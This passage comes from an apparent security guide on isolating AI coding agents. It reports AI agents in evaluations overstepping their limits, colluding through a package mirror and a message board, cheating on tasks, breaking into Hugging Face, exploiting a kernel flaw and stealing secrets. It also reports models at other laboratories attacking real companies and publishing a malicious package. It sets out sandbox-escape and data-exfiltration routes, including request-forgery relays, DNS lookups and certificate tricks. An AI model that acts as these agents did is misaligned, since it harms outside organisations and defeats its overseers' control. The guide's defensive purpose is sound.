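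How much gVisor slows a job depends on how many system calls the job makes. Suppose a test suite takes five minutes and makes 10 million system calls. If gVisor adds 2 microseconds to each call, the suite takes 20 seconds longer, or about 7%. At 10 microseconds, it takes 100 seconds longer, or 33%. Compilers and package installers make many system calls because they open many small files, so the company should time its own builds before choosing.

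Memory is usually the larger overhead of microVMs. Firecracker itself adds only 5 MB per microVM, or about 320 MB for 64 of them. But each guest keeps its own copies of files in memory and doesn't readily return memory it has stopped using, so a host may fit fewer microVMs than containers.

Graphics processors complicate the choice because their drivers are large and handle complicated data from the sandbox. In a container, the agent's code calls the host's driver, and a flaw in that driver can expose the host. gVisor checks requests and forwards them to the same driver, so it reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it. A virtual machine with its own device can keep the driver inside the guest, but only one sandbox can use that device at a time. A bug-fixing agent seldom needs a graphics processor, so the company could run the jobs that do need one on separate hosts and avoid weakening the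 isolation of the others.

### How shared kernels fared in 2026

The year's kernel flaws broadly support ranking containers below microVMs. On 30 June, AlmaLinux (2026), which makes a free Linux distribution, warned of a flaw in the code that splits up large network packets. An ordinary user in a container could use it to become root on the host. The flaw affected only version 10 of the distribution and its preview edition, so companies running older versions avoided it by luck.

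An attacker could also use Copy Fail to cross from one container to another. E2B, the sandbox company, explains that the flaw let a program alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which all containers on a host share. The files on disk stayed the same, so examining only the disk would not have revealed the change. *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) Patches Released* (Wright, 2026) reports that AlmaLinux's fix was available within about two days.

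E2B says its customers were safe because each sandbox runs in a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel and its own copies of files. The argument is sound for this flaw, though E2B sells microVMs and so has an interest in making it. E2B had also left the faulty module out of its kernels, so its customers' safety doesn't by itself show that the microVM boundary works.

*Dirty Frag*, another sandbox vendor's account, comes closer to one. The vendor ran a public exploit for the Dirty Frag flaw in a Docker container and in a Firecracker microVM. In the container, an ordinary user became root in less than two seconds. Seccomp was on but didn't help, because its rules allowed every system call the exploit needed. The microVM's isolation held, even though its kernel was unpatched and the code started as root inside it.

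This is good evidence that a flaw in the guest kernel doesn't automatically compromise the host. It doesn't show much about how hard the host's own code is to attack, because the exploit didn't target that code. The vendor also had an obvious interest in the result.

The case for gVisor rests more on its design. Copy Fail was in the Linux interface for encryption, which gVisor doesn't offer to programs, so a program's request to use it should fail inside gVisor and never reach the faulty code. A company that relies on this should confirm it on a spare host with the gVisor version and settings it uses.

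Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against each other on a shared benchmark, but *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products on six measures, including their attack surface, history of flaws and speed of patching. Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs differed clearly on every architectural measure, but products within each group did not. This suggests choosing the form of isolation before the vendor. According to the study, a fair comparison needs more than one measure.

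### PwnEscape

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) let code inside a virtual machine read the memory of its host. It came to light in October 2026 through a security challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes for agents.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a separate Firecracker microVM, on bare-metal servers rented from Amazon. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai, who found the flaw, saw no misconfiguration and considered the setup stronger than the industry standard. Yibelo mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol for reasoning, though people directed the work and checked its results.

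The flaw was in how the host's kernel handled network packets, not in Firecracker or KVM. When a program in a microVM sends data over the internet, the host's kernel has to receive and forward each packet. The kernel checked that a packet was valid, but later acted on additional data from the guest about the packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. Cimpanu (2026) writes in *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM* that the guest could modify packets after they had passed the kernel's checks.

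The jailer was little help here. It limits what an attacker can do after taking over Firecracker, but the host's kernel, which already had full control of the machine, mishandled the packets.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) separates what pwn.ai showed on Vercel's systems from what it showed elsewhere:

| Result | Where pwn.ai demonstrated it |
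|---|---|
| Reading the host's memory | Vercel's production sandboxes, confirmed by Vercel |
| Crashing the host, with every sandbox on it | The researcher's own machines, set up to match Vercel's |
| Running code as root on the host | The researcher's own machines |

Each packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory, but a guest can keep sending packets. At 10,000 packets a second, it would receive a little over 1 GB an hour, though much of that might be useless or repeated. Vercel said none of the reports it received demonstrated access to customers' data. Yibelo also stressed that the root access finding was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment".

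In November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported a further demonstration that used PwnEscape to leave a Firecracker microVM and run code as root on the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* covered the same work. Neither report names a production system taken over this way, but a company that runs Firecracker should no longer treat it as unlikely that an attacker could gain full control of an unpatched host.

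Severity ratings for the vulnerability varied widely. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) lists 9.3 out of 10 from the kernel's maintainers, 8.8 from Red Hat and "Medium" from Ubuntu. Severity is hard to rate partly because an attacker must already be running code in a guest, which any customer can do on a platform that sells sandboxes to the public.

The main kernel received a fix on 14 October, one day before public disclosure. The fix checks in five places that the checksum data can't alter the part of the packet that the host has already examined. Its author, Red Hat's Michael S. Tsirkin, called it "a defence in depth measure" and noted that a fuller check was still needed where packets enter the kernel. This first fix therefore blocked the known route but left open whether the host trusts too much of what guests send. Blanco reports that pwn.ai expects similar mistakes could exist elsewhere in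 the networking code.

AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) announced test versions of patched kernels on 16 October for releases 8, 9 and 10. A company running one of these releases could have patched its agent hosts within days if it was willing to use the testing channel. Updating the guest kernels would not have helped, because the flaw was on the host.

### Everything that handles the guest's data

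PwnEscape shows that a list of trusted code is incomplete if it includes only KVM and Firecracker. Vercel itself says that isolation depends on both the microVM and the host's network controls holding. The same networking flaw could cross container boundaries too, so PwnEscape doesn't make containers the better choice.

The same reasoning applies to every other host service that receives data from a sandbox. These might include programs that collect logs, save copies of a running microVM, or receive the finished patch. If the log collector runs as root and mishandles a malformed line, an attacker could use that error to escape the sandbox without attacking the virtual machine's own code.

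A shared folder is an even more direct route, as the Claude Cowork case showed. The company should remove services that the agent doesn't need and run the remaining ones under accounts with few rights. It could also copy the finished patch out through a service that accepts only a text file of limited size.

KVM had flaws of its own in 2026. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) describes Januscape, a 16-year-old flaw that let a guest damage the host kernel's memory. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's notice *Linux KVM Hypervisor Escape Vulnerability* reported a public demonstration but no known attack, and advised administrators to patch faster than usual. In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that researchers had used another KVM flaw to read 127 GB of memory from a host at the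 cloud provider DigitalOcean.

Januscape mainly threatened hosts that offered nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The DigitalOcean flaw also involved this feature, on AMD processors. Most bug-fixing agents don't need it, so the company should switch it off for their sandboxes. A company that runs microVMs inside a rented virtual machine depends on the provider to offer nested virtualisation and to patch it, but can avoid this dependence by running them on bare-metal servers.

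Firecracker also had a flaw in its code for connecting virtual devices. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-5747*, the flaw let a root user inside a guest crash Firecracker and possibly run code on the host. Root access in the guest is easy to get, because agent platforms often grant it so that the agent can install packages.

The exposure window model allows a rough comparison between a microVM and a sandbox. Januscape, PwnEscape, the DigitalOcean flaw and the Firecracker flaw make four relevant flaws in a year for a microVM with nested virtualisation. If each stays open for seven days, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is about 7%. Without nested virtualisation, only two of the flaws remain and the chance falls to about 4%. For the earlier example of a sandbox with 24 relevant flaws a year, the chance is about 37%.

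The comparison is rough because 24 was an assumption, and four is only the number of well-publicised cases. It also leaves out zero-days. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that escaped an ordinary virtual machine by combining several flaws, including previously unknown ones. That host used QEMU and had some protections switched off, so a well-maintained Firecracker host should be harder to escape to. The escape is still a good reason not to keep release credentials on a host that runs an agent in a microVM.

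### Sandboxes built into coding tools

Developers often run coding agents on their own laptops, where the coding tool provides the sandbox. Many of these sandboxes work by restricting a process, so they start quickly and let the agent use the compilers and packages already installed. Most of their flaws reported in 2025 and 2026 were in the tool around the sandbox, so kernel updates would not have prevented them.

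Forkast reports that DeepSeek Harness, a coding tool, restricted its agent's access to files with Seatbelt on macOS and with bubblewrap, a small program that builds container-like environments, on Linux. But it left the network largely open. Researchers at OX Security found that code in the sandbox could reach the harness's control interface, which didn't require a password, and give itself full access with no approvals. Either a separate network for the sandbox or proper authentication on the interface would have blocked this route.

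OpenAI's Codex had a different flaw. The part that runs JavaScript didn't isolate the code properly, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026). If a user opened a repository with malicious JavaScript, that code could run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, told OpenAI on 24 February and published the flaw as a zero-day on 28 April.

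When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Rashidi describes two flaws that could take effect before the user answered. One could run the project's code, and the other could send out data such as the user's Anthropic API keys. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65. The lesson for tool makers is to start the sandbox before reading anything from the project, including its settings.

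A correct restriction can disappear later. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) records that Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents, applied one of its network restrictions only when it created a network. Sandboxes that survived a restart of Docker's background service lost the restriction, so a check on the day of installation would have missed the problem.

At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, a contestant earned $40,000 for exploiting Codex through a single flaw in how it sanitized outside input. Contestants also exploited Cursor in two separate entries. Several of the attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendors already knew about. This is mildly reassuring about how well the vendors know their products, but attackers can use a known flaw until the vendor ships a fix.

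Some tools rely on a denylist, a list of commands that the agent may not run. This is much weaker than any of the five forms of isolation, because a shell usually offers many ways to do the same thing. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A denylist may still stop an overeager agent from deleting something by accident.

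Developers also switch off sandboxes that get in their way. A review of 290 misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, also in Rashidi's survey, found that users often had to choose between giving the agent all their files and approving requests constantly. The review proposes a file system that keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and can restore an earlier state. DeltaBox, also in the survey, can return a sandbox to an earlier state in less than ten milliseconds by saving only what changed. Restoring an earlier state would have helped the user whose agent deleted the only copy of a backup, but it can't undo the theft of a password.

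For work on unfamiliar code, a virtual machine on the laptop is better than the tool's own rules. The developer should share only the project's folder with the virtual machine and keep personal keys out of it. Docker on a Mac already runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, because the macOS kernel can't run them directly. Those containers can still read and change any folder the developer has shared.

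### Matching the isolation to the agent

The right isolation depends on who can influence the agent's input, what else is on the machine and how much harm an escape could do. The table is a judgement based on the mechanisms and the cases from 2026.

| Trust in the inputs | Others on the machine | Secrets within reach after an escape | Worst likely harm | Suitable isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
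| The company's own text and code | Only the developer | The developer's ordinary files | Lost work on one laptop | The coding tool's sandbox, with a recent backup |
| The company's own text and code | Internal jobs of similar value | Test credentials | A day of repeated work | A container with unused system calls blocked |
| Public web pages, but no outside code | Other agents of the same team | None | Wrong answers and wasted computing time | A container on a host only for agents |
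| Outside packages or strangers' code | Other agents of the same team | Short-lived tokens for one repository | A malicious change to that repository | gVisor or a microVM, on a host only for agents |
| Outside packages or strangers' code | Other customers | Other customers' data | Theft from many organisations | One microVM per job, on bare-metal hosts |
| Code written to attack systems, as in security tests | Nobody | None | An attack on outside systems | A dedicated machine, with a microVM on it and no route to the internet |

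The coding agent in the example doesn't currently fit any row of the table, because it runs strangers' code on a machine that holds release credentials. The company should move it to a host that runs only agents, which puts it in the fourth row. Each bug report then gets a new microVM with a virtual disk and a network connection, but no shared folder and no nested virtualisation. When the job ends, a service collects the patch and deletes the microVM.

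This needn't be expensive. If the agent handles 200 bug reports a day at ten minutes each, it does about 33 hours of work a day, so on average fewer than two jobs run at once. Even a peak of ten jobs with 4 GB of memory each would need only 40 GB, which fits on one modest server. A second server would let the company patch and restart the first without stopping work.

If the company can make only one change this month, it should move the agent off the build machine, even if the agent stays in an ordinary container. In the rough comparison above, replacing the container with a microVM cuts the chance of an open flaw on a given day to about a fifth, but an escape on the build machine could still let an attacker publish a malicious release to every customer. If the agent escaped on a separate host with no access to the release credentials, the company might lose a repository token and spend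 a day rebuilding the server.

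## What can an agent reach without breaking out of its sandbox?

An agent can reach every system that its network rules and credentials allow, and sometimes whatever those systems can reach. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet got online through an internal service for installing software, and then broke into another company, Hugging Face. Each permitted connection is therefore part of the sandbox's boundary, and the company with the bug-fixing agent should permit only the connections the agent needs for its work.

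### What an injected instruction can use

Suppose the company has moved the agent to its own host, where each bug report gets a new microVM with no shared folder. The agent still has to download the code, install packages, call the model and submit a patch. The easiest way to allow all this is to give the microVM an open internet connection and store the repository token and the model provider's key where any program inside the VM can read them.

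A stranger's bug report could then lead the agent to run a command that sends the token to an outside address. The command is allowed to read the file that holds the token and to open the connection, so this can happen even when the microVM works as designed and the kernel is fully patched.

Closing the open connection can still leave an agent ways to send data out. An agent that may contact only a code-hosting site can post the token there in a public comment. Some servers fetch pages or files on a user's behalf. If a user can make such a server contact addresses that the user can't reach directly, the server has a flaw called server-side request forgery, and an agent can use it as a relay.

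### How OpenAI meant to isolate its agents

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, the benchmark that measures how well models turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own container with a shell, Python and a way to install packages, and separate network rules blocked direct internet access. Packages came from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own network. Agents could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet to fetch packages.

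This design is common, and it is better than letting every container contact public package sites. But it let all the agents reach one server that had the internet access they lacked. Many of OpenAI's research jobs also used the same Artifactory credential.

### Two months of warnings

On 12 May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and answered them. They could communicate this way without exploiting a flaw because the shared credential let them write files. By 26 May, agents had also found a request forgery flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet.

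An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time, but the leaders in charge of incident response still hadn't grasped their significance in July. On 26 June, agents used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

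Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in. It rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had closed particular holes, but the agents could still reach Artifactory, which was still connected to the internet. There were also plenty of other holes to find. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes for a later version list eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI.

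### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents soon had a new message board, this time writing their messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the evaluation organisation METR, found that posting required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

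No outsider directed the agents. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents already knew how to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would check their method, and they hoped to find clues about it on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

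Messages from other agents worked much like injected instructions. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitates to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posts "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

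On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Agents then uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in how Hugging Face's servers process files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose agents were responsible, confirms that they got in this way. From one processing server, the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that a company manages together) over a weekend.

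According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained root access on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published packages. It closed the faulty processing routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

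### The kernel flaw on 19 July

On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off, the agents noticed that an OpenAI worker node in a research cluster was running a kernel with a publicly known flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They adapted a public exploit, got out of an Artifactory container and became root on the node. The flaw had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. CISA later told federal agencies to patch it by 10 September.

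In a separate test run that day, agents using a different internal model found a signing key, which lets its holder make valid access tokens. Earlier agents had stolen the key and left it in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read, and it still worked. Agents gained administrator access to the cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials.

OpenAI reports that its monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and became root on the worker node at 15:59, and responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. A patched kernel would probably not have protected the secrets, since agents had read them more than an hour before the exploit worked. Stopping the runs within two and a half hours of the alert would have prevented agents from reading the secrets and becoming root.

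### Which controls failed

The table covers the whole sequence, including one event that harmed nobody as far as OpenAI could tell.

| Date in 2026 | Boundary crossed | Control that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | From one isolated agent to another | Agents could write to the package service and shared one credential |
| 26 May | From the research network to the internet | The package service sent requests to any address for an agent |
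| 27 June | None that was new; scanning inside the research network | Staff investigated the alert but let the run continue |
| 8 July | From the research network to the internet again | The rebuilt service had the same position between the agents and the internet |
| 9 July | From an outside account into OpenAI's stored container images | The package service filed outside content under a trusted name; OpenAI found no job that ran it |
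| 11–13 July | From the internet into Hugging Face | Servers that processed strangers' files held production credentials |
| 19 July | From a container to its host, and on to the cluster | The kernel had a known flaw, a stolen key still worked, and agents could reach administrative systems |

On 9 July, an agent became root in the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked it. The agent went through Artifactory, the package service, instead. Other agents had been online since the day before, so breaking out of the sandbox gave this agent no access beyond what the package service already offered.

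This account of the controls comes mostly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate the safeguards or the attack on OpenAI's network, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings. OpenAI has a reason to be careful with the facts, because California sued it over the attack, but also a reason to present the failures as fixed. It writes that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident, which makes it easier to catch.

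### Connections left open at other laboratories

Models from other laboratories got online without exploiting any flaw. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection in its tests to a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside testing provider. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of production data.

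In another test, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. In a third test, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded the target was real.

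Anthropic lists the checks that could have prevented this, including validating every internet path beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. Nobody at either company knew of the open connection until late July, although the earliest known case dates from January.

Stating a boundary in the prompt doesn't enforce it. Here, the statement that there was no internet access may have made things worse, because the models used it to explain away real systems as part of the exercise. In its later assessment, Anthropic edited the record of the PyPI case to make it clearer that the internet was real, and reran the model from there. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

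*Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta also blamed its evaluation partner for the internet access that let its model hack an outside organisation. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Irregular as the tester for Meta and Anthropic, and in a case at OpenAI. Irregular replied that this wasn't a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no open issues. The distinction is correct, but it makes little difference to a company that a model has broken into.

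EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) adds a case involving Moonshot AI, whose Kimi model acted outside its test because the list of allowed destinations was too permissive. ComplexDiscovery's original version of the article treats Irregular's OpenAI case as separate from the breach of Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal tests.

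Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the internet access in AISI's case was deliberate, so the sandbox did not fail. According to ComplexDiscovery, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried unsuccessfully to influence the maintainers of real open-source projects. An agent that can post comments can attempt this without a technical attack, so permission to post publicly needs as much thought as permission to run code.

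### Data that left through an approved server

A list of approved destinations can also fail when every entry on it is correct. In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported such a case in Vercel Sandbox, the product that PwnEscape affected in the same month. In this case, the code did not escape the virtual machine. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity. Handling the certificate made the server contact an address that the attacker controlled, and that request carried data out. The filter did not block this because the sandbox contacted only the approved server.

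No patch existed when AIR published. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the problem. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. The public account comes only from AIR, which sells AI security, as Vercel didn't immediately comment. The mechanism is believable because OpenAI's agents did much the same thing with Artifactory. Even a slow leak of this kind matters, since an access token is often shorter than 100 characters.

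### What an agent can do on an internal network

By OpenAI's account, its agents took less than 13 hours to spread through production systems, from one Hugging Face server to several clusters, with no person directing them. Some companies put few controls between their internal systems because of an outdated expectation that an intruder would need weeks to move between them.

A single hijacked agent might be slower than OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, hundreds of them could share discoveries on the message board, and the attack ran over a weekend. But many companies have nobody watching their systems at night, and an agent on the internal network starts with some access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to get into Hugging Face from outside. The company should assume that a hijacked agent can take over any internal system it can contact, and decide which connections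 to permit on that basis.

### Denying connections by default

The network should block every connection from the sandbox except those on a short list. This would have stopped the Anthropic and Meta incidents, because their models used ordinary open connections, but not OpenAI's agents, which already had no direct access.

If anyone can open an account on a listed site, approving that site approves every stranger's pages on it. OpenAI's agents, for example, controlled Hugging Face's servers by leaving commands in a public Hugging Face dataset, which the servers fetched every five seconds. The company's rule should therefore name its own repository and treat reading and writing separately. A filter that checks only addresses can't enforce such a rule, so the company needs a proxy, a server that examines each request and passes on only the permitted ones.

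The agent can no longer look up an error message or read a library's documentation online, which will make it worse at fixing some bugs. The company could give that work to a second agent that can browse but has no credentials or private data. The second agent's answers could still carry injected instructions to the first, but the first agent would have few connections it could use to carry them out.

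### Enforcing the rules outside the sandbox

Code that becomes root in a sandbox can change any rule stored there, so the rules belong on the host or, better, on a separate device. OpenAI's refusal of the direct connection on 9 July shows the benefit of keeping rules outside the sandbox. The company should keep a second set of rules outside the host, because PwnEscape showed that code in a microVM can sometimes take over the host too.

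An agent can still change rules outside its sandbox if it obtains a credential that allows it to. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines. This may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI now separates its riskier jobs from the network at two independent layers and has added controls to prevent a job from changing its own network boundary. These measures slow developers down, because they have to request any new connection a test needs and may have to find out which layer is blocking it.

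An outside filter alone wouldn't have stopped the leak that AIR found. A proxy that ends the sandbox's encrypted connection and opens its own to the approved server probably would have, because the sandbox's certificate would never reach that server. The proxy must not follow addresses in certificates either. Some programs accept only the original server's certificate, so they won't work through such a proxy. The proxy also holds readable copies of private traffic, which makes it worth attacking.

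### Controlling name lookups

Before a program can contact a site by name, it must get the site's numerical address from a name server. If the local name server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, eventually to a server that the site's owner runs. The name in the query can contain data. It can be about 250 characters long, so one lookup can carry an entire access token to the domain's owner, even if the network blocks the connection that would normally follow.

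None of the incidents above depended on this route, though OpenAI's agents used lookups through a relay to map Hugging Face's database servers. Restricting lookups matters because a company that blocks only connections may wrongly believe that no data can leave. The simplest fix is to give the sandbox no general name server and let the proxy look up only approved names. Tests that look up arbitrary names will then fail, as will some tools that ignore proxy settings, and the error messages rarely make the cause obvious.

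### Treating package mirrors as exposed systems

A package mirror is an internal copy of public packages. Companies usually protect it like any other internal tool, but every agent can send it requests, and any agent may be following a stranger's instructions. It needs the same protection as an internet-facing server, including fast patching, its own host and no credentials for other systems.

Two design choices would have stopped most of what happened at OpenAI. If agents can only read from the mirror, they can't leave each other messages in its files or folders. If a separate job downloads packages from a fixed list and copies them in, the mirror can run without an internet connection, so agents can't use a request forgery flaw in it to reach the internet. After the incident, OpenAI went further and removed Artifactory from this research environment.

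The mirror can also hold back new packages for a few days. The malicious package from Anthropic's test was online for about an hour, so even a one-day wait would have protected the 15 systems that ran it. The wait also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception. The larger drawback is that an agent can't try a package that isn't yet in the mirror. This should rarely affect an agent that fixes bugs, because the project already lists its dependencies, but it would constantly affect an agent that starts new projects.

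### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds secrets to approved requests. For example, an agent can ask to read a repository without supplying a token. The broker checks that the request is on its approved list, adds the token, sends the request and returns the response. The token never enters the sandbox, so an agent following an injected instruction can't leak it.

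At OpenAI, agents used the shared Artifactory credential to obtain administrator rights. A broker could have kept that credential away from them. At Hugging Face, the first break-in exposed production credentials because the processing servers held them. It would have yielded much less if those servers could only have requested particular files through a broker.

The broker doesn't check the reason for a request, so a hijacked agent can still make any request on the list. The broker must send each secret only to its own destination. It also has to remove secrets from responses, because OpenAI's agents captured credentials from services that repeated them back. And it should discard any key that the agent supplies. Otherwise, the agent could use someone else's key to send data to that person's account with the same model provider, which is an approved destination.

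Many command-line tools read their key from a file or a setting, so the company may have to adapt them one by one. The broker becomes one of the most valuable targets on the network, as the 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage show. If the broker fails, all agent work stops.

### Short-lived, narrow permissions

Giving credentials a short lifetime protects against those that leak and are found later. The 14 Hugging Face credentials would have been useless to the agents if they had expired an hour after their owners created them. A short lifetime does little against an agent that is already hijacked, because a program making ten requests a second can make 9,000 in the 15 minutes before a token expires.

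During an attack, the scope of the token matters more. A token that can only read one repository and propose changes to it limits the damage to that repository, however fast the agent works. Narrow tokens would also have helped at Hugging Face, where a credential stolen from one processing server led to databases, code, the internal chat system and the company's private network.

Neither measure helps if an attacker has the key that signs the tokens. OpenAI's agents stole Artifactory's signing key on 13 July. Agents used it again six days later, on 19 July, to make themselves administrators, so replacing the key every week would have been too slow.

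Long jobs can fail if a token expires halfway through and nothing renews it. Narrow permissions are harder to manage, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a job needs, and when one fails it is tempting to grant everything. The company could begin with a permissive token in a test repository, record which permissions the agent uses over a few weeks, and then grant only those.

### Separate management networks

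The systems that control other machines, such as the cluster's administration service, the store of secrets and the tools that install software, should be on a network that agents' hosts can't reach. This would have limited the events of 19 July to a worker node and whatever was on it. Hugging Face needed the same separation, since the agents used one stolen credential for its cluster management tool to get a list of about 54 places to try next.

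Most cloud machines have a less visible management route, an internal address that provides the machine's own temporary credentials. OpenAI's agents collected such credentials from Hugging Face's servers. Blocking that address from sandboxes has almost no downside if the jobs don't use the cloud provider's services.

A separate network slows emergency repairs, because engineers first have to log in through a special machine. Automatic tools that used to run anywhere also have to be moved. A small company can get much of the benefit by giving agents a separate cloud account with no permissions in the main one.

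### The connections the bug-fixing agent keeps

For the agent in the example, the controls come down to four needs.

| Need | What the company permits | What an injected instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | The broker reads one repository | Read everything in that repository |
| Install packages | Downloads from a read-only mirror with no internet connection | Install any package in the mirror, including a malicious one that nobody has noticed |
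| Call the model | The broker adds the key and enforces a daily spending limit | Use up the day's budget |
| Submit a patch | A service outside the microVM collects one text file and proposes it to a reviewer | Propose a harmful change |

The library's code is already public, so reading it reveals nothing, and the microVM holds no secrets that the agent could put in a patch. The main remaining risk is a harmful patch that looks like a good one. Network rules can't prevent that, so the company should put some of its effort into careful review and ensure that neither the agent nor its broker can approve a change.

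## How can a claim of containment be tested?

"The agent is sandboxed" is too vague to test, because almost any result would be compatible with it. A company can test a claim that states what rights the code starts with, what must not happen, which configuration applies and how much time an attacker gets. Automatic tests catch many configuration mistakes, and skilled people or strong AI models can find deeper flaws. A clean result shows that a certain amount of effort found no way out of the sandbox, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

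### What a testable claim states

A sandbox that contains code running under an ordinary account may fail when the code runs as root, so a containment claim has to state which privileges the code starts with. For its public bounty, Vercel assumed that hostile code was already root in its container and fully controlled the guest kernel. The company with the bug-fixing agent should assume the same, because its agent may need root to install packages, and a tester who starts with control of the guest kernel doesn't have to spend days looking for a flaw in it.

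A claim of containment should rule out harms, such as one job reading another's data, because a harm can happen without anything that people would call an escape. Cloudflare (2026) described a flaw in its container service that could expose data that earlier workloads had left on a disk. The flaw might well have let one customer read another's files without any code breaking out of its container. A containment claim should also cover crashes. According to The Hacker News, the finder of PwnEscape needed only two packets to crash a test host and every sandbox on it.

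A containment test has to run the agent in the same configuration that people use in practice. Rashidi notes that the Pwn2Own contest ruled out attacks that needed a coding agent to run in an unsafe mode or without permission checks. That rule is fair to the vendors, but a company whose developers use such modes has to test them too.

Time means both how long each job can run and how long the attacker can prepare. A short job limits how much data a slow leak can carry, but a ten-minute job that sent 10,000 packets a second could still have received about 192 MB through PwnEscape. Limiting the job's length doesn't limit preparation, which an attacker can do on their own machines.

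For the bug-fixing agent, now on its own host with a new microVM for each report, the company could write these three claims:

| Claim | Starting rights | Forbidden outcome | Configuration | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Root in one job's microVM, with control of its guest kernel | Reading, changing or crashing anything on the host or in another job's microVM, including data left by earlier jobs | Recorded versions of the host kernel and Firecracker; no shared folder; nested virtualisation off | Ten working days of preparation, then 50 jobs of ten minutes each |
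| Network | The same | A marked text of 40 characters reaches any outside server, except in the patch or in a prompt to the model provider | Current proxy rules; no general name server | The same |
| Release | A stranger's account that can file bug reports and publish packages | A stranger's code enters a release without a reviewer's approval, or a broker's secret appears in the microVM, the patch or a log | Current model, harness, package mirror and broker rules | 200 bug reports over two weeks |

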